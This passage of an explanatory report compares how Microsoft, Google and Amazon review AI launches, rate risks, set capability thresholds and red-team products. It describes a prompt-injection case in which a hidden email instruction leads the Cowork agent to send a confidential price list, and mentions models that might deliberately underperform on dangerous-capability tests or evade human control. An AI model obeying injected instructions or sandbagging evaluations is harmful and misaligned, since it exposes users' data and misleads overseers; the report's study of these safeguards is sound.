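That exception could matter a great deal. Suppose a sales manager tells Cowork to answer this week's supplier emails and send each supplier whatever documents they need. She has arguably approved every reply in advance. One email contains a hidden instruction to attach a confidential price list. Cowork can open any file the manager can, including that list, and the approval step might not stop it from sending the file. Her company would depend on Cowork detecting the attack. Microsoft does not say how specific an instruction has to be before it counts as permission.

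Cowork became available in late March 2026 through Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, and went on general release in June. Microsoft says the early phase limited exposure while the team collected feedback, looked for real-world problems and checked that the safeguards worked. It does not say which problems the team found, or what result would have delayed the general release. The case is good evidence that reviewers considered the right kinds of risk, but outsiders cannot judge from it how much risk remained.

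### Copilot Health

People ask more than 50 million health questions a day across Microsoft's consumer products, including Bing and Copilot. Copilot Health gives them a separate place to ask. Copilot Health's sensitive-use review fits the published criteria more clearly than Cowork's, because bad medical advice can injure someone.

The product team worked with the Office of Responsible AI to identify the risks. Microsoft describes two of them, each of which led to specific design choices. To reduce the risk of answers with no credible source, the team used a US National Academy of Medicine framework for judging health sources. Copilot Health also displays cards written by Harvard Health, a medical publisher, for more than 500 common conditions and treatments.

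The other risk was that users would leave out something important, like the traveller with calf pain who doesn't mention a long flight. The team designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions, such as how long a symptom has lasted and how bad it is. It asks them only if the user agrees, so someone who wants a quick answer may still get one that lacks the necessary context.

Clinical and safety experts helped design large automated tests, and specialists tried to provoke failures in unusual cases. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries helped evaluate the product. This is much more outside expertise than Microsoft describes for Cowork. But the company does not report how often the clinicians found an answer unsafe, how far they agreed with one another, or what score the product had to reach, so readers can infer little about the result from the number of clinicians.

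In May 2026 Microsoft released Copilot Health to selected users in the United States aged 18 and over. It chose this group to match the participants in its pre-release research. The limit was sensible because the team had less evidence about how teenagers or people in other countries would use the product.

### Who can stop a launch?

Microsoft has some rules that should stop a product automatically. Its staff cannot deploy another company's application for a restricted use. Under its separate framework for the most advanced models, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. The team behind Ask Microsoft, an assistant on the company's website, halts deployment if the assistant's scores on automated tests for safety and faithfulness to sources fall below a set standard.

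Most releases involve no such clear line. Reviewers can require safeguards, and a team that has not added them has presumably not passed. But in the chapters on release decisions in its 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports, Microsoft does not say which person or body can refuse a launch, or who decides if a reviewer and a senior product executive disagree. The 2024 report describes experts and product leaders agreeing on next steps, which suggests that they usually negotiate. Employees who think a decision is wrong can raise concerns, anonymously if they wish, and Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI.

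Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also had a joint Deployment Safety Board for the most capable models. Microsoft said in 2023 that the two companies had set up the board's process in 2021 and used it to review several models before release, including GPT-4. A 2022 test of Bing in India later raised doubts about whether Microsoft always waited for the board's approval.

It is unclear whether the board still meets or could block a release. When Microsoft described its collaboration with OpenAI in 2024, it cited each company's own safety rules but did not mention the board. Its 2026 report does not mention the board either, though this does not prove that the companies have closed it.

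### How many releases do they review?

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews, or about ten per working day, and more than 450 sensitive-use cases. In 2024, it counted more than 1,300 generative AI reviews.

A single product can account for several reviews. In 2024, teams submitted cases when they moved a product to a newer model, added images or sound, or supported more languages. Microsoft also describes the 2,500 inconsistently in its 2026 report, as "releases" that it assessed, features or products that it reviewed, and cases that teams submitted for guidance. These totals may differ because a team could submit a case and then abandon the product.

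Sensitive-use cases have grown more slowly, from 300 in 2023 to more than 450 in the latest year. Nearly 30% of the latest cases, or roughly 130, were custom systems that Microsoft built for particular customers. About a fifth of these systems were for healthcare and the life sciences, and a tenth were for financial services. Microsoft's reviewers can consider the specific customer and purpose of a custom system, which they usually can't do for a general platform.

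It is less clear how many releases involved agents. In the summary of its risk management work, Microsoft says that 30% of the nearly 2,500 generative AI releases did, which would be about 750. In two other places, it says that more than 30% of the sensitive-use cases involved agents, which would be about 140. Both could be true, but the sensitive-use figure has better support because Microsoft repeats it and explains which kinds of product it covers.

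Microsoft's chapters on release decisions give no count of the launches that reviewers refused, delayed or sent back for major changes. Such a count would be hard to interpret, since a good reviewer might persuade a team to drop a dangerous feature months before the team asked for approval. But without it, the published totals mainly show how much work the reviewers did, and readers can't tell how many launches they stopped.

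## How do Google, Amazon and other cloud companies review releases?

Google reviews models and applications separately. A committee at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the company's Gemini models, approves model releases. Applications go through internal launch software, reviews by central experts, and other committees. Amazon has a central governance team and sets requirements for its product teams, but it publishes much less than Microsoft or Google about how it approves launches.

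### How Google approves a model

In February 2026, Google identified Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the committee that approves model releases. Its very short description leaves out who sits on the forum, what evidence they need to see, and what happens if they disagree with a model's developers.

Ten months earlier, in its answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire, Google described another body at Google DeepMind, the Responsibility and Safety Council. During a model's development, the council reads the initial ethics and safety assessments of any new abilities and gives the developers feedback. It later reviews test data on the model's performance. Early feedback is useful because developers can still change how they train the model, whereas just before launch they may have to choose between adding a filter, limiting access and delaying the release.

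Google said in 2025 that the council's decisions "inform" releases, which is a weaker claim than saying the council approves them. Google did not mention the council when it described its governance forums in 2026, so it is unclear whether the Launch Review forum replaced the council or takes advice from it.

### How Google approves an application

If Google itself built the hotel assistant on Gemini, the Launch Review forum would already have approved the model, but without considering refunds or guests' emails. The assistant would therefore need a separate review. Central experts might ask what happens when a guest's email contains a hidden instruction, and a committee for applications might discuss the launch.

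Google does not say whether every application goes through all of these steps or only the riskier applications do. It also does not explain what questions the launch software contains, so outsiders cannot compare them with Microsoft's intake questions.

Reviewers use test results to help decide whether a product needs more protection. Some of the tests check whether the product follows the company policies that apply to it.

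A company may approve a release for only one group of users at a time. Google says it starts with its own employees, then gives a product to trusted testers outside the company, then opens it to a small share of users. It also adds countries and languages in phases, and requires extra tests and safeguards before it lets anyone under 18 use a product. Reviewers can correct a mistake more easily when few people have access, though the early users bear more of the risk.

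### Google Cloud's products and custom projects

Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI services to businesses, describes its reviews in *Google Cloud's Approach to Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaganovich, Kanungo and Hanssen, 2024). According to the paper, reviewers assess a generative model, then assess it again when a team builds it into a product or service. Engineers, product specialists and experts in privacy, law and safety take part in launch reviews. The reviewers also check whether a product keeps Google's promises to customers about their data.

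Google Cloud has introduced many models through private releases, in which selected customers try a model before it becomes generally available. Staff use the feedback to improve the product and update its documentation. If reviewers find a risk, Google can make a technical change, add a restriction to the terms of service, or give customers a tool to protect themselves. An updated account from Google Cloud (2025) describes much the same process, although the web page lists a placeholder, "DOME Test Author", as its author.

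Some of these remedies leave work for customers. For example, customers can adjust many of the content filters, and they have to read the documentation to learn a model's known limits. When customers adapt a model with their own data, Google Cloud manages the development of the underlying model and expects them to evaluate the risks of the complete system.

Google Cloud, like Microsoft, also builds systems for particular customers. Kaganovich and colleagues say that specialist teams assess these custom projects at an early stage, but give few details. The fullest description is an older one by Frey (2020), then a director in Google Cloud's AI business. *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* explained that Google Cloud had one review process for its products and another for deals that involved custom AI.

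Google reviewed deals well before anyone signed a contract, which made it easier to refuse because Google had not yet promised the customer anything. Reviewers had already examined the standard products, so they could focus on what was unusual about the customer's plan.

The product reviewers met for live discussions and considered each of Google's AI Principles in turn. Standing members of the review committees came from across Google and ranged from junior employees to senior executives. Several had backgrounds in social science, philosophy or ethics. The committees could narrow a product, add guidance or contractual terms, or decide not to proceed. For facial recognition, Google Cloud released a tool that recognised only celebrities instead of a service that could identify anyone.

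Frey argued against using a checklist to decide which projects are acceptable, because the answer depends on how the technology, the data and the setting combine. Her committees relied partly on precedent, which she compared to case law. This approach suits difficult cases but is slow. A company that constantly launches AI features cannot discuss each one at length, which may be why Google now uses software to handle many application launches. It is unclear how many products still get the kind of discussion Frey described.

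Google once had a similar process for the whole company. According to Google's *AI Governance reviews and operations*, an undated web page, a central team carried out ethical reviews before launch and consulted experts on subjects such as human rights and fairness. In an undated summary of the process, Google said any team could ask for advice and that reviewers decided whether to pursue an application. A council of senior executives made the decisions that might affect several products.

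In these older accounts, Google says plainly that reviewers could turn a project down. In its 2026 account of application reviews, it mentions the possibility of requiring more protection but not of refusing a project, though reviewers may still have that power.

### The 2025 revision of the AI Principles

Google's reviewers use its AI Principles as a guide, so a change to the Principles can change what they approve. Google published the first version in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to identify targets. That version included a list of applications the company would not pursue. Kaganovich and colleagues were still citing the list in October 2024. It covered:

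- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

On February 4, 2025, Google removed its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, AFP reported in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google said the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018. It now says it will pursue AI projects where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that the new text also calls for suitable human oversight, due diligence and ways to collect feedback. The text still refers to international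 law and human rights, but as principles that this oversight should follow.

Under the 2018 text, Google could already proceed with a technology that carried a material risk of harm if the benefits substantially outweighed the risk. That test did not apply to weapons, but the revision removed this exception.

If a defence ministry had asked Google Cloud in 2024 to adapt an image model to select targets for missiles, a reviewer could have refused by citing the ban on weapons, without estimating the benefits. In 2026, a reviewer would have to weigh civilian deaths against the country's security, and two reviewers might reasonably reach opposite conclusions. The new standard gives Google more discretion to accept such work and makes the outcome depend more on the reviewer.

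Reviewers also had to use judgment when applying the old list, for instance to decide whether causing injury was a technology's main purpose or a side effect of some other use. Google keeps separate rules on prohibited uses and harmful content. The revision probably made little difference for an ordinary product such as the hotel assistant, because nobody would have classed it as a weapon or an unlawful surveillance tool.

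### Google's responsibility team moves

In August 2026, Google was preparing to move about 90 AI responsibility staff out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the part of the company that handles public policy and lobbying. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September. Some people inside Google feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the team might lose access, presumably to the models and the people who build them.

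Moving the team to a different chain of command could reduce pressure from colleagues who want to release a model. But global affairs has its own interest in how Google's products look to governments, and a team there might hear about problems later than it would at DeepMind. It is unclear from either account whether members of this team sit on the Launch Review forum, so it is hard to say how much the move affects approvals.

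### Amazon's requirements for builders

In its October 2025 answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire, Amazon said that a central Responsible AI Governance team coordinates with responsible AI teams in different parts of the company. The aim is to keep policies current and apply them consistently as technology and risks change.

Amazon's responsible AI teams write requirements for "builder teams", the employees who make its AI products. They then assess each builder team's progress against those requirements and against Amazon's eight dimensions, such as fairness and controllability. If Amazon built the hotel assistant, a responsible AI team might require the builders to let the owner turn off refunds, which would fall under controllability, and later check whether they had done so.

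Amazon does not publish the requirements. It also speaks of assessing "progress", which could mean a strict check before launch or a periodic discussion of how a team is doing. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Amazon would let a team that had met nine requirements out of ten release its product.

Amazon is more specific about its most advanced models. Staff evaluate them against the capability thresholds in Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* during training and before release, and again before major updates that could make them much more capable. But Amazon's answers focus on its Nova models, and a new shopping or Alexa feature could carry serious risks without coming near those thresholds.

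An undated Amazon job advertisement, reposted on another site, describes work on systems for builder teams to "demonstrate conformance with responsible AI expectations". Another, also undated and reposted, mentions software that would classify risks automatically and find gaps in compliance. These suggest that Amazon wants evidence from its builders and not just a general commitment. But companies advertise jobs partly to build things they do not yet have, so the advertisements are weak evidence of how reviews work today.

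Amazon's *Risk Manager, AGI Responsible AI*, also a job advertisement, describes a post connected with the group that builds the company's most capable models. The duties include holding office hours for developers and reporting regularly to managers. Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI* describes a scientist, Chentao Ye, who works on responsible AI during pretraining, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of data. Like Microsoft's champions, these specialists work alongside the people who want a release, so it is more important to know whether anyone outside the group checks the result.

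Amazon's company-wide account, *Our approach*, does not explain how the company reviews releases. It says Amazon brings together experts in security, privacy, science, engineering, public policy and law. It also reports more than 70 responsible AI tools and other offerings, more than 500 research publications, and tens of thousands of hours of staff training. Like Microsoft's case counts, these totals measure activity. The AWS responsible AI page mainly covers tools and advice for customers and does not explain how Amazon approves its own releases.

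### How the companies compare

The table compares Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It does not cover IBM, Oracle, Alibaba or Tencent, which also sell generative AI through their clouds.

| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a review** | A generative AI release or a major change to one, with extra review for sensitive uses | The launch of a model or application; Google Cloud also reviews early custom projects | A new advanced model or major update; for other products, not stated |
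| **Who carries it out** | Senior responsible AI experts, plus the Office of Responsible AI for sensitive uses | The Launch Review forum for models; central experts and other committees for applications | Responsible AI teams across the company, coordinated by a central team |
| **Are reviewers independent of the product team?** | Partly: central staff are separate, but champions work inside product groups | Partly: central experts review applications, but the model forum belongs to the laboratory that builds the models | Unclear: a central team exists, but some specialists work with the model builders |
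| **Who can refuse a launch** | Not stated for most releases | The Launch Review forum for models; not stated for applications | Not stated |
| **What the company publishes about outcomes** | Numbers of reviews and selected case studies | A safety report on Gemini 3 and selected case studies | An evaluation of the Nova Premier model for severe dangers |

Of the three companies, Google is the clearest about who can refuse a release, but only for models. If its Launch Review forum approves releases, it can presumably also refuse them. None of the three companies names a person or committee with the same power over ordinary applications.

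All three companies have central reviewers who are not on the product team but still work for a company that wants to sell the product. Their independence depends on details that the companies mostly leave out, such as who sets a reviewer's pay and whether a senior executive can overrule an objection. Microsoft publishes how many cases its reviewers handle, but Google and Amazon give no such figure in their accounts of how they govern releases.

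Amazon may have detailed requirements and strict reviewers that it chooses not to describe, so its short account does not prove that its reviews are weaker. A business choosing between the three clouds would have to ask Amazon what its builders must do before a launch and who checks that they have done it.

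## How are risks rated, and when is a product judged safe enough to release?

Staff can rate everyday harms, such as a leaked address or a wrong answer, by how likely they are and how much damage they would do. This doesn't work well for extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, because nobody knows how likely they are. For those, Microsoft, Google and Amazon use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do.

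### Rating likelihood and severity

AWS explains the rating method step by step in its guide for customers. Sara Liu, who co-wrote the guide, conducts risk assessments as part of her work on the AWS responsible AI team. But AWS doesn't say in the guide whether Amazon's own teams follow the same steps.

Staff first describe how people will use the system and list everyone it could affect. They then identify possible harmful events by considering qualities such as fairness and robustness. They rate the likelihood and severity of each event on separate scales, and look up the combination in a grid called a risk matrix. In the AWS example, a rare event of low severity counts as very low risk. Staff rate the risk to each group separately, since a fault that annoys one group may seriously harm another.

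The companies rate each risk twice. The first rating gives the inherent risk, which is the risk before counting any safeguards. The second gives the residual risk, which is what remains with the safeguards in place.

Suppose a phone company plans a support assistant that reads customers' account records. Its team rates the severity and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two numbers, so the highest possible rating is 25. The team worries most that the assistant will show one customer another customer's records. They give this risk a severity of 4, because the records include bank details, and a likelihood of 3, because the assistant can open any account. The inherent risk is therefore 12.

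The engineers then add permission checks so that the assistant can open only the logged-in user's account. A leak would do as much damage as before, so severity stays at 4, but likelihood drops to 1, which makes the residual risk 4.

AWS suggests keeping the highest rating when several events fall under the same dimension. Suppose the team has also noticed that customers type card numbers into the chat, and that the company's support staff can read them in the logs.

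| Privacy event | Inherent risk | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant shows another customer's records | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Support staff can read card numbers in the logs | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| **Rating for privacy** | **12** | **8** |

The permission checks don't reduce the risk from the logs, so the privacy rating falls only to 8. Keeping the highest rating stops a team from hiding one serious risk among several trivial ones. But a product with ten risks rated 8 gets the same summary as a product with only one.

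AWS lets each organisation decide what level of risk is acceptable. If the phone company accepts scores up to 10, it can launch the assistant now, but if its limit is 6, the engineers have to address the card-number risk first. Either way, the decision relies on the team's belief that the permission checks cut the likelihood to 1, which filling in the matrix does not test.

### How a matrix can mislead

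The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the main objections in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). One is that a matrix can put two risks in the wrong order. For example, a matrix might have likelihood bands of 1–10% and 10–100%, and a severity band for harm to 100–1,000 people. One product has a 9% chance of harming 990 people, and another has an 11% chance of harming 110. Both are in the same severity band, but the second is in the higher likelihood band, so the matrix ranks it as the greater risk.

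Multiplying each probability by the number of people gives an expected harm of about 89 people for the product with the 9% chance and about 12 for the other. The matrix ranks the second product as the higher risk, although the first has about seven times the expected harm.

Multiplying scores on five-point scales creates a similar problem, because the scores only rank severity and likelihood. An event with a severity of 4 might do a hundred times as much damage as one with a severity of 2, but its score is only twice as high. A catastrophe that almost never happens (5 × 1) gets the same rating as a trivial annoyance that happens constantly (1 × 5). Cox warned that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when severe events tend to be rare and mild ones common. This is probably true of many generative AI products, which make small mistakes constantly and do serious damage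 only occasionally.

The reasons for using a matrix are mostly practical. A team can calculate expected harm only if it knows figures like 9% and 990, and a team launching a new kind of assistant rarely does. Google has far more data than most companies, but its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls its estimates of harm from weapons scenarios "highly uncertain" because there is so little past evidence. Google made the estimates anyway, to help decide which scenarios to study first, and a matrix serves much the same purpose. A matrix also makes an engineer, a lawyer and a support manager answer the same two questions about each event, and it leaves a record that someone can challenge later.

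Cox advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgments behind them. A product team could do this by using the matrix to sort a long list of risks, replacing guesses with test results where it has them, and sending any event of the highest severity to a reviewer, however unlikely the event seems.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

With a capability threshold, a company assesses what a model would let someone do if they tried to build a weapon with it, so it does not need to estimate how often people will try. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had published policies of this kind, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

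Many of the thresholds refer to "uplift", which is how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than without it. Amazon says researchers can measure this in a controlled trial, in which one group has access to the model and another doesn't.

The table compares Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Amazon's framework from 2025.

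| | Microsoft (February 2026) | Google (April 2026) | Amazon (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangers tracked** | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control, harmful manipulation | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and models that evade human control | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research |
| **Levels** | Low, medium, high and critical, but no levels yet for loss of control or manipulation | A critical level for severe harm; a lower, "tracked" level for CBRN weapons and for models that evade control | One threshold for each danger |
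| **What happens** | A high or critical rating requires safeguards that bring the model down to low or medium | Safeguards and a residual risk assessment, plus a safety case at a critical level | No release until the safeguards are adequate |
| **Who decides** | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | "The appropriate governance function" | Senior leadership |

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google requires one only for a model that has reached a critical level. It introduced the lower, tracked levels in April 2026 to catch risks that are significant but not severe.

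### How Microsoft applies its levels

Microsoft screens its most advanced models before it tests them for dangerous abilities. Staff run standard tests, called benchmarks, of general skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. They choose benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, since a test that every model passes can't show which one has improved. Microsoft screens the models during the first stage of training, after each main stage and before release. It repeats the screening at least every six months.

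A model that does well enough then gets a deeper assessment. Staff try to bring out its full abilities, for example by giving it tools or by fine-tuning it (training it further) on the dangerous skill. They rate the model before counting safeguards (inherent risk) and again afterwards (residual risk). Microsoft has promised to pause development and deployment if it cannot bring a risk down to medium.

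For weapons, the rating depends on who gets the help and what they could do with it. A model is a medium risk if it gives some help to a person with a relevant PhD who is developing a known threat. It is a high risk if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general scientific education, and a critical risk if it makes a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and use.

Screening on general skills could miss a model that is dangerous in only one field. For example, a small amount of extra training in virology could make a moderately capable model dangerous without doing much for its planning or software engineering. Microsoft also screens models it has fine-tuned, but only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. It says it wants to move towards testing for the dangerous abilities directly.

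The framework has a bigger gap for loss of control and manipulation. Microsoft added these risks in February 2026 and says it is still researching how to test for them and how much of each to accept. Until it sets levels for them, it can't decide whether a manipulative model is safe enough to release by applying its rule that every risk must be reduced to low or medium.

The framework names the people who decide, unlike Microsoft's reports on ordinary releases. Executive officers receive the ratings and a recommendation, which they can approve or reject. The recommendation must include arguments that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh that risk, and that the safeguards and documentation are good enough for a secure release.

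### How Google and Amazon apply theirs

Google sets each critical level by working out how a model could cause severe harm and then identifying the minimum abilities it would need to do so. It also sets an alert threshold for each critical level, meant to warn staff that a model could reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff examine how close it is to the critical level and plan a response.

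When a model reaches an alert threshold, one permitted response is for Google to change the threshold, if its staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. This is sensible when a test has turned out to be too easy, but outsiders would need to see Google's reasoning to know whether the change was justified.

Google recommends how strongly to protect a model from theft at each critical level. It recommends the strongest protection for a model that could, at about the same cost, do the work of any Google team that improves AI. A thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build much more dangerous ones.

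Amazon uses a simpler procedure. Staff first test the limits of a model's abilities in what Amazon calls a maximal capability evaluation. They then test whether the safeguards are adequate. If a model crosses a threshold, the testers report to the company's lawyers, its chief security officer and the senior vice president in charge of the team that built the model. Senior leaders approve the safeguards and make the final decision. Like Microsoft's vice presidents, the senior vice president has a product to release, so the process relies heavily on the chief security officer and the lawyers being free to object.

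### Would the companies reach the same answer?

Suppose tests show that a model gives people with a chemistry degree meaningful help in making and using a known chemical weapon. Microsoft's framework rates that as a high risk, which the company must reduce before release. A model crosses Amazon's threshold only if it would let people who are not experts in the subject reliably produce and use the weapon, so Amazon could decide that this model had not crossed it. Google would consider how much harm to expect, and might place the model at its critical level, at its tracked level or below both.

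Much of the difference comes from words such as "meaningful", "material" and "severe", which the companies do not define numerically. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI developers, criticised OpenAI on similar grounds and recommended that it make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they can fit different models while the science is young. That is a fair point, but qualitative thresholds also mean that two careful reviewers could rate a model differently from the same results.

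The companies also have to decide what to compare a model with. Amazon's threshold counts only the help a model gives beyond what people can get from other public research and tools. As public AI models improve, that baseline rises, so a new model has to be more dangerous to cross the threshold. Google avoids this in its critical levels for misuse by measuring a model's help against a world without generative AI.

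Other companies' models can still affect Google's final decision. If a rival has already released a model that is equally dangerous and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This can be true of any single release, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest. Google acknowledges part of the problem when it says some of its safeguards will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

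### Amazon's evaluation of Nova Premier

Amazon has published two evaluations that show how its thresholds work in practice. The earlier one, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), covers what was then Amazon's most capable model. Everyone who wrote it worked at Amazon, but two outside organisations reviewed parts of the work: Nemesys Insights on weapons and METR on automated AI research.

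Nova Premier scored 48% on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, compared with 34% for its predecessor, Nova Pro. Nemesys then gave Nova Premier 120 prompts about biology and had three experts score each answer without seeing each other's scores.

The model refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18%, and answered the remaining 65% (78 prompts) directly. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as requests it should definitely refuse, so it failed on 61% of all the prompts they had marked that way. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

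Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. This is much less reassuring than Amazon's summary that outside reviewers agreed the model was safe to release. The exercise also covered only biology and had no comparison group of people working without the model. It could therefore show that the model answered dangerous questions accurately, but not how much those answers added to what people could already find, which is the basis of Amazon's threshold.

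In tests of cyberattack skills, Nova Premier answered security questions better than Nova Pro but did no better on 40 practical puzzles that involved breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. In at least one puzzle, content filters stopped the model before it finished the attack. Amazon's security staff also tried to get the model to write malware and find unknown flaws in software, and judged that it met the company's requirements.

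The filters make these results harder to interpret. A test with safeguards on measures residual risk, whereas Amazon's framework calls for finding the limit of what a model can do. If an attacker stole the model or got around the filters, the inherent risk would apply instead. In its part of the review, METR noticed that filters had been running during some of the AI research scenarios and recommended repeating certain tests without them.

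METR's main conclusion was that Nova Premier had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Its staff read full records of the model's attempts at six AI research tasks and rescored the results. Every solution either failed to work or was clearly worse than the reference solution.

Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of Nova Premier worked together or competed. Automated judges flagged behaviour for review in 56% of the scenarios, compared with 33% for Nova Pro. Amazon attributed the higher rate to the model's capacity for more complex interactions and said none of the behaviour crossed a threshold. It declared the model safe for public release.

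### Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon's next evaluation addressed the weakness in the biology test. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Nemesys measured uplift with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys judged that the model was below the overall threshold for weapons, but found that people who used it did meaningfully better on the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack.

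Amazon responded by improving its filters and watching more closely for conversations on the subject, although its framework did not strictly require this because the model had not crossed a threshold. Amazon does not report repeating the study with the improved filters, so it is unclear how much they reduced the uplift.

The published account also leaves out how large the uplift was, what the comparison group could use, and how much uplift would have put the model over the threshold, so readers can't tell whether the model passed easily or narrowly. On Microsoft's scale, the same result might have counted as high risk, depending on how skilled the participants were and whether better planning would have helped them carry out an attack.

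Standard test scores could not have settled the question, because solving written problems is very different from making a weapon in a laboratory. Nova 2.0 Lite did outscore expert virologists on a very hard test of virology laboratory skills, with 29% against their average of 22.1%, even though the experts had internet access. The trial with people is better evidence, so the missing figures matter more.

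For cyberattacks, the testers added realistic practice networks and let the model work alone before a person stepped in to help. They found only a marginal improvement, which was in cloud security. Amazon's framework refers to uplift for a moderately skilled attacker, but the evaluation at one point describes the threshold as uplift for a non-expert. A model could help a moderately skilled attacker a great deal without being much use to a non-expert, so a company that tested only for uplift to non-experts could miss a real danger. The evaluation's final judgment on cyberattacks does use the threshold for moderately skilled attackers.

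METR again agreed that Nova 2.0 Lite did not cross the threshold for automating AI research. It said it relied mainly on results Amazon had shared, along with information that helped it rule out that the tests had badly understated the model's abilities. METR's opinion is therefore an independent reading of Amazon's evidence and depends on that evidence being complete. Amazon concluded that the model was safe to release.

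### Google's evaluation of Gemini 4 Argon

Google tested its latest major model for a wider set of dangers. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers three kinds of misuse (weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation) as well as loss of control. Independent testers also examined the model for the three kinds of misuse. Google separately checked whether the safeguards covered the right requests and how well they withstood jailbreaks.

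Google's staff also considered whether the model might have recognised the weapons tests as tests and deliberately done badly. A model that hid its abilities this way could stay below every capability threshold and still be dangerous. Filters can also hide a model's abilities, but testers can switch the filters off.

Google found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. This matters because a model reaches one of Google's critical levels when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Google is well placed to measure that from its own research records, but outsiders can't easily check the result because those records are internal.

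Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on September 30 as "rolling out soon" and promoted it partly for cyber defence. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported the same day that security teams got it first. This fits Google's framework, which treats a small or private release as less risky than a public one, so a model can be acceptable for selected users before it is acceptable for everyone. It also gives defenders a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same tool. The protection this delay provides depends on how carefully Google checks early users and whether defenders can fix what they find before the wider release.

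## How are products tested before release?

The phone company cut its likelihood rating from 3 to 1 because its engineers believed the permission checks worked. Its staff can test the assistant to find out whether they do. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the assistant misbehave, for example by persuading it to open another customer's account. A single success shows that the flaw exists. In systematic measurement, staff run a large fixed set of test inputs and calculate the defect rate, which is the share of tested outputs that break a stated rule.

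Microsoft uses red teaming mainly to identify risks and measurement to evaluate them. Staff can't count a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, so they use the red team's discoveries to help decide what to measure. But a red teamer who makes the assistant fail in an afternoon has learned little about how often customers would run into the same problem. The phone company would need to measure that frequency to justify a likelihood rating of 1.

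### Who does the red teaming

Microsoft's AI Red Team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, and Microsoft says it did 1.5 times as much testing as the year before. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed over 350 exercises that year, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. Neither company explains how much work an operation or exercise involves, so the figures don't show which company tests more.

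The AI Red Team concentrates on high-risk products, so it tests only a small part of what Microsoft releases. Microsoft said in 2025 that the developers of other products generally do their own red teaming, with tools and guidance from experts, and that reviewers look at the results before launch. Developers know their product well, but they may share the assumptions that led to its flaws.

Automation lets testers try more attacks. PyRIT, a free program from Microsoft, generates many variations of an attack written by a person and scores the model's responses. Amazon also tests its Nova models with both manual and automated red teaming, standard benchmarks and human ratings of the answers. Its developers use the results to improve the model or the tests, then repeat the process.

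### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI Red Team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products from 2021 to October 2024.

Testers usually start with a possible harm and work backwards to find what could cause it. For an assistant that summarises email, the harm might be a user clicking on a malicious link, and the cause might be a scammer's email containing a hidden instruction. The testers record who is acting, what methods that person uses, which weakness makes the attack possible and what damage follows. The product team is responsible for fixing the weakness.

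Some tests simulate users who mean no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a product to show harmful content to an ordinary user by accident than to someone who worked to extract it. In one operation, testers played distressed users, including one grieving a loved one and one talking about self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people by hand, because a single picture of a male boss could not show whether the generator was biased.

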